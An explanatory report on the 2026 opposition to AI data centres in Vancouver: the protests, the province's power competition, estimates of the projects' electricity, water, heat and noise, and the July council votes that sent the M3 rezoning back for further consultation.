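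COPE's councillor, Sean Orr, was more hesitant than its candidates. He joined the May march but told CTV News he was trying to keep an open mind and avoid a "kneejerk reaction". He knew that the Vancouver sites differed from the big American ones and that their cooling liquid was to be recirculated. He also wondered whether computers were the best use of scarce city land. In June he was still wary of a knee-jerk reaction, but now asked who would pay for grid upgrades and how soon the chips would be obsolete. In August he told Fishman that his biggest concern was the lack of rules for properly assessing the effects of such projects.

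Lowan and COPE also asked different governments to act. A provincial moratorium could have covered Kamloops as well as Vancouver, while a city moratorium could have covered only the two Vancouver sites. Data storage had been allowed at the downtown site since 2023, so council would have had to withhold permits there as well as rezonings.

Taleeb Noormohamed, a Vancouver MP and parliamentary secretary to the federal AI minister, responded to the opposition in June by telling The Tyee that "data centres are getting built" and that Canadian businesses and researchers needed them. Premier David Eby accepted that water was a concern but said the province already had rules for future data centres.

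### Protests across Canada

The June march was part of a national day of action. Haché said that groups in 13 other cities across British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario and New Brunswick had coordinated protests for the same Saturday. The Regina protest, the fourth in that city, opposed a 300 MW data centre that Bell wanted to build just outside it. People from Olds, a small town in Alberta, joined marches in Calgary, Red Deer and Edmonton. The developer Synapse had proposed ten data centres in Olds, with a 1.4 GW gas-fired power plant whose capacity was more than fifty times M3's planned load. Kayla Piccinin, an Olds resident who lived about 130 metres from the site, said she was "not necessarily anti-AI".

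Vancouver's data centres were small by comparison and would run mostly on hydroelectricity, so warnings about gas turbines and air pollution applied much less to them. The complaint about consultation was more relevant. Anne Pasek, who studies data centres and climate politics at Trent University, told Vancity Lookout that communities lacked the "information, processes and time" to weigh these projects. What's On Queer BC's *Say 'No' to AI Data Centres in Vancouver*, a call to join the June march, went further, describing a data centre as "already a done deal" by the time local people hear of it. That was wrong about M3, which council had yet to vote on, but closer to the truth about the downtown site.

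The Vancouver campaigners could cite Hamilton, Ontario, as an example. On 4 June hundreds of people gathered at Hamilton's city hall to oppose a data centre on former steelmaking land (Heslop, 2026, *Hundreds gather at Hamilton City Hall to protest AI data centre*). Residents submitted 1,688 comments. On 24 June, three days before Vancouver's second march, Hamilton's council backed a one-year moratorium, with a final by-law due in July. The Breach said the moratorium might be the first in Canada. In Manitoba, the premier had rejected a 500 MW project near Winnipeg after a petition gathered more than 13,500 signatures, fewer than the Vancouver petition had by the end of June.

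Organisers in several places also talked regularly in a group chat, and groups in about a dozen cities ran campaigns on a website built by Nick Tsergas, a health journalist in Hamilton. His Hamilton page listed where every candidate in the municipal election stood on data centres, and some candidates wrote in to say that their views had changed. No AI Vancouver soon began asking Vancouver's candidates for their views.

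## The objections examined: electricity, water, heat, jobs and public money

Residents who wrote to council about M3 in July gave very different figures for its electricity use. In the letters the City of Vancouver published, one Mount Pleasant resident compared it with the use of up to 40,000 households, and another writer with 100,000 homes. A third quoted a York University estimate that a typical 100 MW data centre uses 438,000 to 700,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, about as much as 40,000 to 64,000 Canadian households. That estimate equates to about 11 MWh per household and assumes that the data centre runs, on average, at 50 to 80 per cent of its maximum.

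### Electricity

At full load all year, Telus's three sites would use

150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,314,000 MWh,

or about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh). The same sum for each Vancouver building, using York's household figure, gives:

| | Maximum load | Electricity in a year | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, Telus's figure | 26 MW | 228,000 MWh | 21,000 |
| M3, the city's figure | 40 MW | 350,000 MWh | 32,000 |
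| 150 West Georgia | 100 MW | 876,000 MWh | 80,000 |
| All three sites | 150 MW | 1,314,000 MWh | 120,000 |

The figure of 40,000 households was a little high for M3. The figure of 100,000 was at least three times too high for M3, though it would be a fair guess for the whole cluster. At York's more realistic running rates, the cluster would use as much electricity as 60,000 to 96,000 homes.

BC Hydro delivers roughly 55 TWh in an ordinary year, so the cluster at full load would use about 2.4 per cent of it. That is a large share for one company, given that the International Energy Agency expects all data centres worldwide to use just under 3 per cent of global electricity in 2030, according to a Canada's National Observer story carried by iNFOnews. On a very cold winter evening, when demand on BC Hydro's system can reach about 11,000 MW, the cluster's share would be closer to 1.4 per cent.

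Guerric Haché of No AI Vancouver told Daily Hive that AI data centres "strain the electrical grid". The grid can absorb 150 MW, but other customers want the same power. BC Hydro expects demand to grow by 15 per cent or more by 2030, or about 8,000 gigawatt-hours, according to CFJC Today. New supply is coming more slowly. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported that BC Hydro's latest call for renewable power drew 14 proposals for more than 9,100 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly double what it wanted. BC Hydro chose projects that will supply about 3,500 gigawatt-hours by October 2033, according to *British Columbia accelerates clean electricity growth with latest BC Hydro call* (2026), a statement from the renewable energy industry association CanREA. That seems to be well short of the target, and Telus's cluster alone could use more than a third of the new supply.

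The companies' main answer was that the power would be clean. Telus's figure of 98 per cent renewable is a fair description of BC Hydro's usual mix. It is a weaker guide to the effect of new demand, because the dams can't raise their output whenever demand rises. In dry years BC Hydro imports a lot of electricity, some of it from places that burn gas. The province may soon burn more gas itself. Cruickshank (2026), in *B.C.’s data centres are getting tangled up in politics and protests*, reports that the Conservative government elected in the autumn told its energy minister to remove barriers to gas-fired generation, mainly to supply mines and gas export plants. The extra emissions from a Vancouver data centre would still be far lower than from one with its own gas turbines, but probably higher than the average mix suggests.

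### How the province rations power

The provincial government responded to worries about the grid with the competition for up to 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres. BC Hydro may allocate less than the full 400 MW. It told applicants in *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) that it would decide how much to allocate after assessing supply and demand. A winning applicant isn't guaranteed power, but may go on to the ordinary connection process, in which BC Hydro works out whether the local grid can carry the load and what it would cost to strengthen it.

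Applicants must offer at least 10 per cent more than the standard rate. They can improve their chances by offering a higher price or by letting BC Hydro cut their supply more when power is short. A bid from a place where the grid needs expensive work scores worse on cost-effectiveness, but the bidder can make up for that in the same two ways.

BC Hydro also closed some loopholes. A company can't buy an old factory with a 50 MW connection and use the power for a data centre without competing. It also can't divide a large project into phases of less than 10 MW to stay under the threshold. But it can enter several sites separately, each with its own limit of 145 MW.

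The price premium probably wouldn't put off many AI companies. At the 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that the brokers CBRE quoted for M3, a 10 per cent premium on 65 MW would add about $4.4 million a year, while the chips using that power could easily cost a billion dollars. The cap rations the power instead, as demand was already about twice that limit. Cruickshank reports that BC Hydro received 15 applications for almost 800 MW. BC Hydro put off the decision, due in September, until after the provincial election and the change of government. In early December it still could not say when it would announce the results.

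Telus's 85 MW almost certainly fell outside these rules, or at least outside the competition, because Telus described the power as "secured" on 11 May, when the competition had months to run. The Government of British Columbia (2026) had promised in January that well-advanced projects could carry on under the old process. Telus's projects may have qualified that way, and some of the power may be supply that the Kamloops data centre already had, but there is no public confirmation of either. Asked whether it would treat the Telus and Bell projects separately, BC Hydro replied that it does not comment on particular projects.

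The remaining 65 MW would probably have had to compete, since the Government of British Columbia required larger, less advanced projects to enter the competition. If so, this requirement covered less than half of the cluster. Developers already in BC Hydro's queue could enter the competition and keep their place.

### Household bills

Emily Lowan, the provincial Green leader, told Fishman that adding AI data centres to the grid meant "higher energy bills for working families". Haché made the more defensible claim that the centres "could" raise prices.

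A large new customer can push other people's rates up or down. Suppose it uses *q* kilowatt-hours a year and pays a price *p* for each, while supplying it costs the utility an extra *m* for each. The amount that everyone else must make up is

S = (m − p) × q.

When BC Hydro has spare power and room on its lines, *m* is low. The new customer then helps pay for dams and lines that the other customers would have to pay for anyway, and *S* is negative. When BC Hydro has to buy power from new wind farms and build lines to carry it, *m* can be higher than *p*, in which case the other customers cover the difference.

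With the minimum premium, CBRE's price rises to about 8.6 cents. If new supply and wires cost 12 cents, the shortfall on 1.3 TWh would be roughly $45 million a year. Spread across all of BC Hydro's sales, that would add about $9 a year to the bill of a household using 11 MWh. If they cost only 7 cents, the same household would save about $4. The 12 and 7 cents are assumptions chosen to show a range, and BC Hydro's real costs could fall outside it. The 85 MW that was probably not subject to the premium would add about another dollar.

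Telus's cluster alone was therefore unlikely to change anyone's bill much. The whole 400 MW allocation would add more, about $24 a year per household on the same pessimistic assumption.

Opponents often pointed to the United States. Fishman cites Consumer Reports, which found that American households' power bills rose by 7.1 per cent in 2025, and by as much as 20 per cent in the worst-hit states, partly because of AI data centres. That evidence applies only partly to British Columbia, where electricity is priced differently. In parts of the eastern and midwestern US, power plants sell their capacity through auctions that pay old and new plants the same price. A forecast of heavy demand from data centres can raise that price for the whole region before anyone has built them. BC Hydro owns most of its power plants, and a public regulator sets its rates according to its costs, so new demand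 does not make power from an old dam more expensive.

But the cost of new lines and power plants is a problem in both places, and so is the risk that a utility builds for a customer who then leaves. Milind Kandlikar, a professor of public policy at the University of British Columbia, warned in the iNFOnews story that AI infrastructure could end up as "stranded assets" if technology or demand changes. BC Hydro requires bidders to put up a bank guarantee but returns it once the site has power. After that, customers depend mostly on the data centre staying in business, though BC Hydro's ordinary connection terms may call for other security.

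Adrian Dix, then the energy minister, said the competition showed that the province had learned from places where data centres had done economic harm. Saskatchewan went further in August with a rule that makes developers supply their own electricity (Friesen, 2026, *Saskatchewan tells new data centres to bring their own power*). The rule protects other customers from most of the cost of new generation, but it is likely to mean more gas-fired power, because Saskatchewan does not have British Columbia's dams.

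### Water

Letter writers mentioned water almost as often as electricity. One, newly arrived from the United States, said AI data centres waste as much water as a city like Vancouver consumes. Another thought that even a closed-loop system would use as much as several golf courses. Westbank promised on its application page to minimise water use, and a person who worked next door to M3 asked what that meant.

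It depends on how the building gets rid of its heat. In an evaporative system, warm water trickles through a cooling tower on the roof and some of it evaporates, which carries heat away. Evaporating a kilogram of water at outdoor temperatures takes about 2.4 megajoules. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so removing it entirely by evaporation takes

86,400 seconds ÷ 2.4 ≈ 36,000 kilograms,

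or 36,000 litres a day. At M3 that would be 0.9 million litres a day for 26 MW and 1.4 million for 40 MW. Both Vancouver buildings together, at 126 MW, would evaporate about 4.5 million. A tower also has to drain some water regularly to keep minerals from building up, which might add a quarter.

That is a lot of water, about what 20,000 people use at home. But it would be less than half a per cent of the region's supply, since Metro Vancouver, the regional authority, supplies roughly a billion litres a day. The comparison with a whole city is far off. Data centres do sometimes use water on this scale, though. Fishman mentions a Microsoft site in Etobicoke, Ontario, with approval for up to 39.75 litres per second, or 3.4 million litres a day.

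One letter quoted a much more alarming figure from a UN report, that data centres worldwide used 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025. If they used about 500 TWh of electricity that year, which fits the International Energy Agency's projections, that is 9 litres per kilowatt-hour. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes only 1.5 litres. Most of the UN total must therefore be water that wasn't used for cooling the computers, presumably water used to generate their electricity, so the total is a poor guide to how much M3 would take from Vancouver's supply.

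Telus planned a closed loop, but the heat still has to leave the building. If the loop passes it to the outside air through dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, the building needs very little water but more electricity for fans. If the loop passes it to a cooling tower, the building can use nearly as much water as any other evaporative design. City staff replied to residents that Vancouver's building by-law has rules on recirculating cooling water, but a cooling tower also recirculates most of its water, so the reply doesn't settle how much water the building would use.

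Telus promised to use 90 per cent less water than "traditional data centres" but gave no figure in litres. If it meant data centres cooled entirely by evaporating water, the two Vancouver sites would use about 450,000 litres a day at full size. M3 would use a little under 100,000 of that, about as much as 400 people use at home. The City of Nanaimo expects a data centre there that is not for AI to use up to 69,000 litres a day. Telus also planned to use recycled water from BC Place at the downtown site, but didn't say how much the stadium could provide in a dry August.

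City of Vancouver staff also concluded in their report that M3 required no larger water main, based on an engineering firm's estimate of the building's water needs. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate dates from January 2025, eight months before the city received Westbank's drawings, and planners often size mains for firefighting, which can need far more water than everyday use.

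Metro Vancouver's restrictions made even modest water use hard to defend. Since 1 May they had banned lawn watering, filling decorative fountains and most washing of driveways. The rules covered outdoor use, so they would not have stopped a cooling tower from running. A tower would also need the most water in July and August, when demand from the heating networks is lowest and the reservoirs are falling. Telus's design could well have kept water use low, but residents could not check because the companies published neither a daily maximum nor a description of how M3 would release its heat in summer.

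Rachel Kitchin, a campaigner at the environmental group Stand.earth, also raised concerns in the iNFOnews story about PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals in some cooling systems that can contaminate soil and water if they leak. Many direct-to-chip systems use water mixed with antifreeze instead. Telus did not name its coolant in the May announcement, so the risk at M3 is unknown.

### How much heat the city could use

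Telus's claim that its waste heat could warm 150,000 homes is possible as a yearly total. Split among that many homes, 126 MW is 840 watts each, or 7.4 MWh a year, which is about what a Vancouver apartment might need for heating and hot water.

That is a constant 840 watts per home, but a home needs several times as much on a cold January night. The data centre could therefore supply part of the heat for 150,000 homes but could not replace their boilers.

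At full size, 150 West Georgia would, by a rough estimate, produce more heat in a year than the whole downtown steam network could sell. The network serves buildings with about 50 million square feet (4.6 million square metres) of floor area, according to Daily Hive. If those buildings use 75 to 125 kilowatt-hours of heat per square metre each year, a plausible range in Vancouver's mild climate, they need between 350,000 and 580,000 MWh a year. 150 West Georgia would give off 876,000 MWh.

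The mismatch is much worse in July. On these assumptions, the network's average load is 40 to 66 MW. If summer demand is a quarter of that, the buildings could take 10 to 17 MW, and the data centre would have to release more than 80 MW some other way. Some of the heat in the steam would come from the electricity that runs the heat pumps, so the network could use even less heat from the chips. The first stage, with the 39 MW that BC Hydro was to supply, would be a closer match for the network, but more than half of its heat would still be wasted in midsummer.

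Kandlikar thought the downtown site had an advantage over M3 because it sits directly above a heating plant, but said it was unclear whether the promised savings would appear in practice. M3 has advantages too, since the city's hot-water pipes run along Quebec Street beside it, and supplying hot water requires a smaller rise in temperature than supplying steam. The difficulty at M3 is the amount of heat. The City of Vancouver asked Westbank to show how heat recovery could grow in phases with the network's demand, which suggests that staff did not expect the network to take all the heat at once.

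Opponents were therefore right that the scheme works best in the colder months. It also does the most good then, because heat from the chips can replace steam that Creative Energy would otherwise make by burning gas.

### Summer heat and noise near M3

One Mount Pleasant resident feared that M3 would create a "heat island" reaching up to ten kilometres, and reminded council of the heat dome, the deadly heatwave of 2021. That distance is implausible for a building of this size. 40 MW spread over a circle with a ten-kilometre radius is about 0.13 watts per square metre, while the midday summer sun delivers 800 or more. Even over one square kilometre, it is only 40 watts per square metre. A big data centre on farmland can also warm its surroundings by replacing plants with roofs and asphalt, but M3's roof already exists.

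People living beside the building have a stronger case. Warm air from rooftop coolers doesn't spread evenly, and on a still night some of it could drift towards open windows. Several nearby buildings have no air conditioning. An airflow study could estimate the effect, but the city's draft conditions did not require one.

Noise is also a local problem. One opponent exaggerated it by writing that data centres are worse than any plane or car. A supporter exaggerated in the other direction, writing in the letters of support published by the City of Vancouver (2026) that new ones are "silent to the outside world". Most of the sound comes from fans, pumps and cooling equipment on the roof, which run day and night, and from backup generators, which run during power cuts and regular tests. Kitchin pointed out that diesel generators also pollute the air.

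Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If M3's rooftop equipment produced 75 decibels at ten metres, someone 200 metres away would hear about 49, or less if other buildings stood in between. The World Health Organization recommends an average of no more than 40 decibels outdoors at night. Traffic noise in Mount Pleasant probably exceeds that, so it might mask a steady hum for much of the day, but less so at 3 a.m. The 75-decibel figure is a guess, because Westbank had not yet chosen the equipment. Quieter fans or a good acoustic screen could reduce the noise considerably.

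City staff answered that the noise by-law would apply. Their draft rezoning put M3 in the by-law's intermediate zone and let the Director of Planning consider noise when deciding on rooftop equipment above the height limit. The draft set no separate noise limit for the data centre, which left much of the decision about noise to the permit stage, when residents have less say.

In November, Alberta's government proposed a blunter rule that would keep data centres at least 600 metres from homes, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). M3 would easily fail that test, as would nearly any site in central Vancouver. But many of Alberta's projects are far larger and would generate their own power on site, so the rule is little guide to how far a 26 MW conversion needs to be from homes.

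### Jobs and land

Haché called AI data centres "dead weight to a city" because they employ fewer people than offices or community services on the same land. This is right in terms of jobs per square foot. The three sites total about 715,000 square feet, and Telus forecast 525 permanent jobs, or one for every 1,360 square feet. An office typically has one worker for every 150 to 250 square feet, and light industry perhaps one for every 500 to 1,000.

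If the jobs were distributed in proportion to floor area, M3 would have about 70 and the downtown site just under 300. If used entirely as offices, at 200 square feet per person, M3 could hold 400 to 450 people. The 583,000-square-foot office tower that council approved downtown in 2020 could hold about 2,900. Telus's forecast may itself be too high, since 3.5 jobs per megawatt is high for a data centre of this size. In its May announcement, Telus mentioned only "hundreds" of operations jobs. The 1,000 or more construction jobs would be temporary, and an office conversion would also have required construction workers.

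The downtown tower stalled, though, because companies had stopped renting space, and an empty office employs nobody. The comparison depends on whether demand for offices recovers during the decades that either building would last. M3 is also on industrial land, and the draft zoning required at least two-thirds of the permitted floor space to be for industrial uses, so going back to offices throughout would not have complied.

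Many letter writers wanted homes instead. City staff replied that M3 stands on protected industrial land where city policy does not support housing, so turning down the data centre would not have produced any. One supporter, a software engineer, called the conversion a sensible use of such land. Staff's argument that the project suited an area known for its digital media, biomedical and technology jobs is weaker, because the plan for that area is to increase the space for such jobs, and a building full of computers would replace some of it. The housing objection has more force downtown, because one of Westbank's earlier designs there included homes.

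Opponents also noticed that Westbank would pay the city $0 in development levies. This was mostly because the city charges the levies on added floor space, and Westbank proposed none. A developer converting the same building to another commercial use within its existing floor area might also have paid nothing. If staff were right that the basement equipment counts as extra floor space, Westbank would have owed levies on up to about 36,000 square feet.

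Telus's largest economic claim, $9 billion, is the hardest to assess. Its announcement described the sum first as money going into the Canadian economy and later as economic value to British Columbia, and gave no period or method. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, told Canada's National Observer that data centres usually employ few people once they open, and that the bigger gains go to whoever owns the data and the technology. Canadian researchers could also benefit. Rahul Krishnan, who develops machine learning tools for health care at the University of Toronto, said computing power in Canada would help people who work with medical records that are hard to send abroad. That benefit would be the same if the data centre were in Kamloops instead of Vancouver.

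### Public money

Haché also argued in July that federal investment meant the data centres were costing the public money. By then, the Government of Canada had said that it had neither committed nor distributed any funding. Vancouver Tech Journal put the same caveat at the top of its report on the May announcement. The Logic's description of Ottawa as "in talks to back" the plan was more accurate than Haché's claim.

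The confusion is understandable, because a federal minister had announced the project beside Telus's chief executive and the press kept calling it government-backed. *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* (Nichols, 2026) used the phrase in November, when the terms of the federal memorandum were still not final, according to Galea and Castaldo. The backing consisted of being chosen for talks and the publicity that came with it. There is no record of a federal grant, loan or purchase for the Vancouver sites.

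The public could still have ended up paying. If BC Hydro sold the power for less than it cost to supply, other customers would subsidise the data centres through their bills. City staff had tried to prevent a similar subsidy in the heating network by making Westbank pay for the equipment that would deliver M3's heat. If Ottawa had agreed to buy computing time from Telus, taxpayers would have received a service for their money, but the purchase could still have been a subsidy if the price was too high or the government didn't need that much computing.

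## July 2026: the council votes and the third protest

Twelve days after the second march, Lucy Maloney, OneCity's only councillor, proposed that Vancouver write rules for data centres before approving any more. On 9 July, Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres* called the proposal a pause, although the word does not appear in the motion.

Maloney (2026), in *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, asked staff to work out a "Data Centre Public Impact Requirement". A developer would have to commission a third party to assess a project's water use, greenhouse gas emissions, air pollution, noise and heat before getting a rezoning or a permit. The assessor would also compare the jobs the project offered with those from other industrial uses of the land. Staff would also look into a business licence for data centres, with yearly publication of their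 water use, power use and noise levels, and into ways to get more public benefits from developers.

Maloney also wanted to know whether the noise by-law dealt properly with low, continuous machine noise, and asked staff to compare noise complaints at 175 West Cordova Street, another building that was becoming a data centre, from before and after its conversion.

These rules would have given M3's neighbours several answers they lacked. Neither Telus nor Westbank had published a daily figure for water, and the city's draft zoning set no separate noise limit. The rules would have covered M3 whatever its size, because Maloney discussed "hyperscale" data centres only in the preamble and set no minimum size in the rules. They did not address household power bills, presumably because the city has no authority over BC Hydro's rates. A bigger weakness was that the developer would hire the assessor,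 which gives the assessor a reason to judge the project leniently.

The proposal did amount to a pause for M3. Staff were to report back on the assessment, the licence and the public benefits before the rezoning, and council was not to schedule a decision until it knew the project complied. Maloney asked for less at 150 West Georgia, where the zoning already allowed data storage. Staff would only suggest ways to make sure the developer there complied before getting a permit.

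### The votes of 14 and 15 July

The M3 application came before council on Tuesday 14 July. Maloney first tried to move it to the next day's committee meeting, where council was due to debate her own motion. Rebecca Bligh, who had run with ABC in 2022 but no longer sat with the party, seconded the postponement. All seven ABC members voted against it.

Council then passed a motion by Lisa Dominato of ABC to send the application to a public hearing. Sean Orr of COPE and Pete Fry of the Greens voted against, and Maloney abstained. The City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 14, 16 and 21 July do not record their reasons. Many residents had asked for a hearing, but Orr and Fry may have thought it was too soon, with Maloney's motion coming up the next day.

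The hearing was set for the evening of Thursday 23 July, nine days away. The Vancouver Charter requires at least a week's notice, so the city had about two days to publish it.

On 15 July the Standing Committee on City Finance and Services, which consists of the whole council, debated two motions about technology. In one, Mike Klassen of ABC proposed that staff look into a "flagship" innovation hub, a building where start-ups, investors and researchers could work together, like Station F in Paris or Newlab in New York. Staff would look for a site and for federal and provincial money, and report back by mid-2027. The motion passed after one member of the public spoke for it and one against.

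Maloney's motion drew 21 speakers, all in favour. It lost, with all seven ABC members opposed. The City of Vancouver's minutes name only those who voted against a motion, abstained or were absent, so the totals below count everyone else as a yes:

| Date | Motion | Result | Opposed, abstaining or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Maloney: move the M3 report to the next day's committee | Lost, 4–7 | ABC's seven members opposed |
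| 14 July | Dominato: send M3 to a public hearing | Passed, 8–2 | Fry and Orr opposed, Maloney abstained |
| 15 July | Klassen: study a technology hub | Passed, 5–2 | Maloney and Orr opposed, four absent |
| 15 July | Maloney: develop rules for data centres | Lost, 3–7 | ABC's seven members opposed, Fry absent |
| 21 July | Montague: return M3 to staff | Passed, 10–0 | Mayor Ken Sim absent |

ABC treated this motion more harshly than Maloney's others that day. According to the City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026), the minutes of the committee meeting, the majority referred her proposal on temporary shade to staff and rewrote the one on childcare, but voted down the data centre motion without offering an amendment. The hearing may have been one practical reason. Staff could hardly have written new rules in eight days, so passing the motion would have meant cancelling a hearing that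 council had called only the day before. Council cancelled the hearing anyway six days later.

CTV News' *Council debates AI data centres within Vancouver* (2026) mentioned New York's moratorium alongside Maloney's plan to "slow down construction" of two downtown data centres. Only one of the sites is downtown, construction had not begun on either, and Maloney had not proposed a general moratorium.

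Dellplain (2026), in *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*, presented the two motions as evidence of a growing split over technology. The votes do show such a split, but the motions didn't conflict. Klassen's motion did not mention data centres, and a council could easily want both a start-up hub and rules for data centres. Maloney told Dellplain that she opposed the hub mainly because the technology industry already had plenty of money and the city's budget was tight. She said the city should be neither "unquestioning cheerleaders for AI" nor "immovable naysayers".

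### How council cancelled the hearing

On Tuesday 21 July, two days before the hearing, Dominato brought an urgent motion to postpone it. The motion cited about 579 written submissions, a "substantial number" of people registered to speak and an exceptionally full council schedule. Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* reported that council chose instead to start by undoing its vote of 14 July. Dominato withdrew the motion and moved to reconsider that vote.

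Dominato then tried to withdraw the second motion too, this time with Maloney's support. Orr and four ABC members objected, which apparently made it a 5–5 tie, and a tied motion fails. Council then unanimously reopened the earlier vote. Brian Montague of ABC, seconded by Orr, moved to return the application to staff "for further consultation with the public". All ten members present agreed; Sim was away.

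The project went back to review, as council had not refused the application and Westbank had not withdrawn it. Council set no deadline or format for the extra consultation. M3 kept its industrial zoning in the meantime, so Westbank still could not put a data centre there. The vote did not directly affect 150 West Georgia, for which Westbank had yet to file its new design.

Dominato's first motion would have kept the application headed for a hearing, and council would only have had to set a date and publish notice. Montague's motion required staff to bring the application back and council to vote again on what to do with it. Opponents gained several months but no longer had a guaranteed hearing, because the law made one optional for M3 and the next council could decide the rezoning at an ordinary meeting.

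The delay made it nearly impossible for Telus to open the data centre by the end of 2026, because council would not vote on the project until after the election on 17 October.

### Why council put off the decision

Montague's motion gave two reasons, the "unusually high level of public interest" and the volume of council business. Both were real.

A hearing from 6 to 10 p.m. would have had room for at most 48 five-minute speeches, with no time for a staff presentation or councillors' questions. Council did not state in its motion how many people had registered to speak, but if there were only a tenth as many speakers as written submissions, they would have needed nearly five hours. Letters were still arriving. The file of objections that the City of Vancouver published that week included one that ended "WE DO NOT WANT IT," from a writer in Renfrew-Collingwood, several kilometres from M3.

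Orr blamed the shortage of time on the FIFA World Cup, which Vancouver co-hosted. He told Fishman that council did not sit during the tournament, so an unusual number of applications reached it in July. The minutes council approved on 14 July fit this account. Apart from one committee meeting on 6 July, they covered meetings held between 20 May and 10 June, which suggests that full council had a break of about five weeks.

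The agenda for the meeting that began on 14 July included 28 reports, five applications for referral to a hearing and 37 by-laws. Council added reserve sessions on several days, including a Saturday. Montague warned that even with these sessions, the time available would fall "significantly short" of what was needed, and ABC used its majority to cancel a committee meeting scheduled for 29 July and free up more time.

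Other council business soon ran over its scheduled time. A hearing on the Villages plan, which would allow more homes and shops in 17 neighbourhoods, began on the evening of 14 July and continued on the 20th, according to City of Vancouver's *Roundup of Business at City Council for the week of July 13* (2026). The committee that rejected Maloney's motion on 15 July stopped at 10 p.m. without finishing a motion on a renters' office. City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 28 and 29 July show that council returned to it two weeks later.

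Council could probably have found time for M3, though, if it had put the project ahead of other business. A hearing can continue on another night, as the Villages hearing did. The first two reserve sessions after 23 July would not have helped much because so many members had approved leave. At most five of the 11 members would have been free between 6 and 8:30 p.m. on Friday the 24th, and at most four around midday on Saturday. Most members were available on the evenings of the 27th and 28th, but council wanted those sessions for the rest of its agenda.

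The two official reasons also don't fully explain why ABC changed its mind within a week. Staff had counted the 579 submissions by mid-June. Council knew on 14 July that its schedule was too full, because it spent part of that day rearranging it. ABC still voted for a hearing on 23 July. The main new facts by 21 July were the number of people who had signed up to speak and how slowly the first week had gone.

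The election may have mattered too. The Tyee (2026) and Daily Hive both wrote that council had "punted" the decision until after the election, and that was the effect. At a hearing on 23 July, ABC's members would have had to listen to hours of criticism and then approve or reject an unpopular project 12 weeks before they faced voters. Rejecting it would have meant going against their staff's advice and a plan that Sim had publicly supported.

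On 21 July, ABC's councillors also left a series of motions by Fry and Orr to the next council, using a notice rule to send them to a committee meeting on 18 November, a month after the election. One of Orr's motions would have set rules for how the city's politicians and staff use AI. Fry challenged the decision to schedule a motion on school meals so late, but lost.

This evidence is circumstantial. No ABC councillor has said on the record that the party delayed M3 for electoral reasons, and Orr, Fry and Maloney, who had little reason to protect ABC, also voted for the delay. If ABC hoped to keep data centres out of the campaign, the delay was a poor way to do it, because every candidate could now be asked how they would vote. Torin LaRocque, who had called the first march, told Fishman that the delay had turned data centres into an election issue.

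### "Turning out works" or "fortunate timing"

Campaigners treated the cancelled hearing as a victory. Solomon Yi-Kieran, the COPE council candidate who had spoken at the first march, told Fishman that "it shows that turning out works". Yi-Kieran thought the delay would at least give people more time to fight the data centres. Emily Lowan, leader of the provincial Greens, said it showed a "hunger for community consultation".

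Orr, the party's sitting councillor, agreed that the public had succeeded in delaying the hearing, but said "it really came down to fortunate timing." Council had too many hearings and too few days, and M3 was one of several applications with a long list of speakers.

Orr's view has considerable merit. In a quieter month, council would probably have let the hearing run over two or more nights, as it had in 2025 for Westbank's project at Commercial Drive and Broadway. The defeat of Maloney's motion also shows that turning out in person has limited influence. Twenty-one people came to City Hall to support the motion and nobody spoke against it, but no ABC member voted for it.

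But the backlog affected every project on the agenda, so it doesn't explain why council postponed this one. Council had referred four other applications to public hearings at the same meeting and did not reverse any of those referrals on 21 July. M3 stood out because of the number of people who had written in or signed up to speak.

Public pressure had also made a difference before July, when the large number of comments led staff to recommend the optional hearing. Without those comments, there might have been no hearing to cancel, and ABC could have approved the project on 14 July. At that meeting, council approved another rezoning, for a 12-storey building on Cambie Street, without a hearing.

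Yi-Kieran was therefore right that turning out had an effect, although the letters and speaking requests probably mattered more directly than the marches. It is unknown how many people wrote in because of a march. Most of the 579 submissions may well have come after Telus's announcement in May, when the protests also began, so the effects of the announcement and the protests are hard to separate.

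### The rally of 26 July

No AI Vancouver held its third protest for Sunday 26 July at 1 p.m., outside the Vancouver Art Gallery.

 

The group had planned it as a stationary rally instead of a march. Guerric Haché, one of the organisers, told Daily Hive three days beforehand that this would give participants more time to meet each other, hear about next steps and take part in "community-building activities as we reorient towards the election". He added that the rally would benefit drivers by not blocking traffic.

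The change of format made sense after that week's events. Both earlier marches had ended at City Hall, where council had yet to vote on M3. By 26 July, no hearing or vote was expected soon, and the people who would eventually decide had not yet been elected. The group now needed volunteers for a campaign that would last until October, and it is easier to recruit them from a stationary crowd.

The advance list of speakers included parents from PACES, the group that wanted a pause on AI accounts in Vancouver schools, and union leaders from the film industry. Daily Hive called the union both Local 891 of IATSE, the stage and screen workers' union, and the Canadian Animation Guild. Local 891 represents film crews in British Columbia and the guild is a separate branch, Local 938, so it is unclear which was due to speak.

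No politicians were on that list, though it may not have been complete. Green and COPE politicians had spoken at the earlier protests. Leaving politicians out would have suited a group that wanted to pressure candidates from every party.

Haché said openly that the organisers hoped to show "a concrete electoral risk to politicians who refuse to commit" to pausing hyperscale data centres. Maloney's motion would have gone a fair way towards the rules they wanted on impacts and community benefits, but it had no clause on public participation. The vote on it still gave campaigners a useful record of which council members had opposed even asking staff for rules.

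Daily Hive expected hundreds of people to attend. The police, the press and the organisers do not seem to have published a count of how many did, so it is unclear whether the movement was still growing after June, when the organisers estimated a crowd of 1,000 to 1,200. There also seems to be no detailed account of the speeches.

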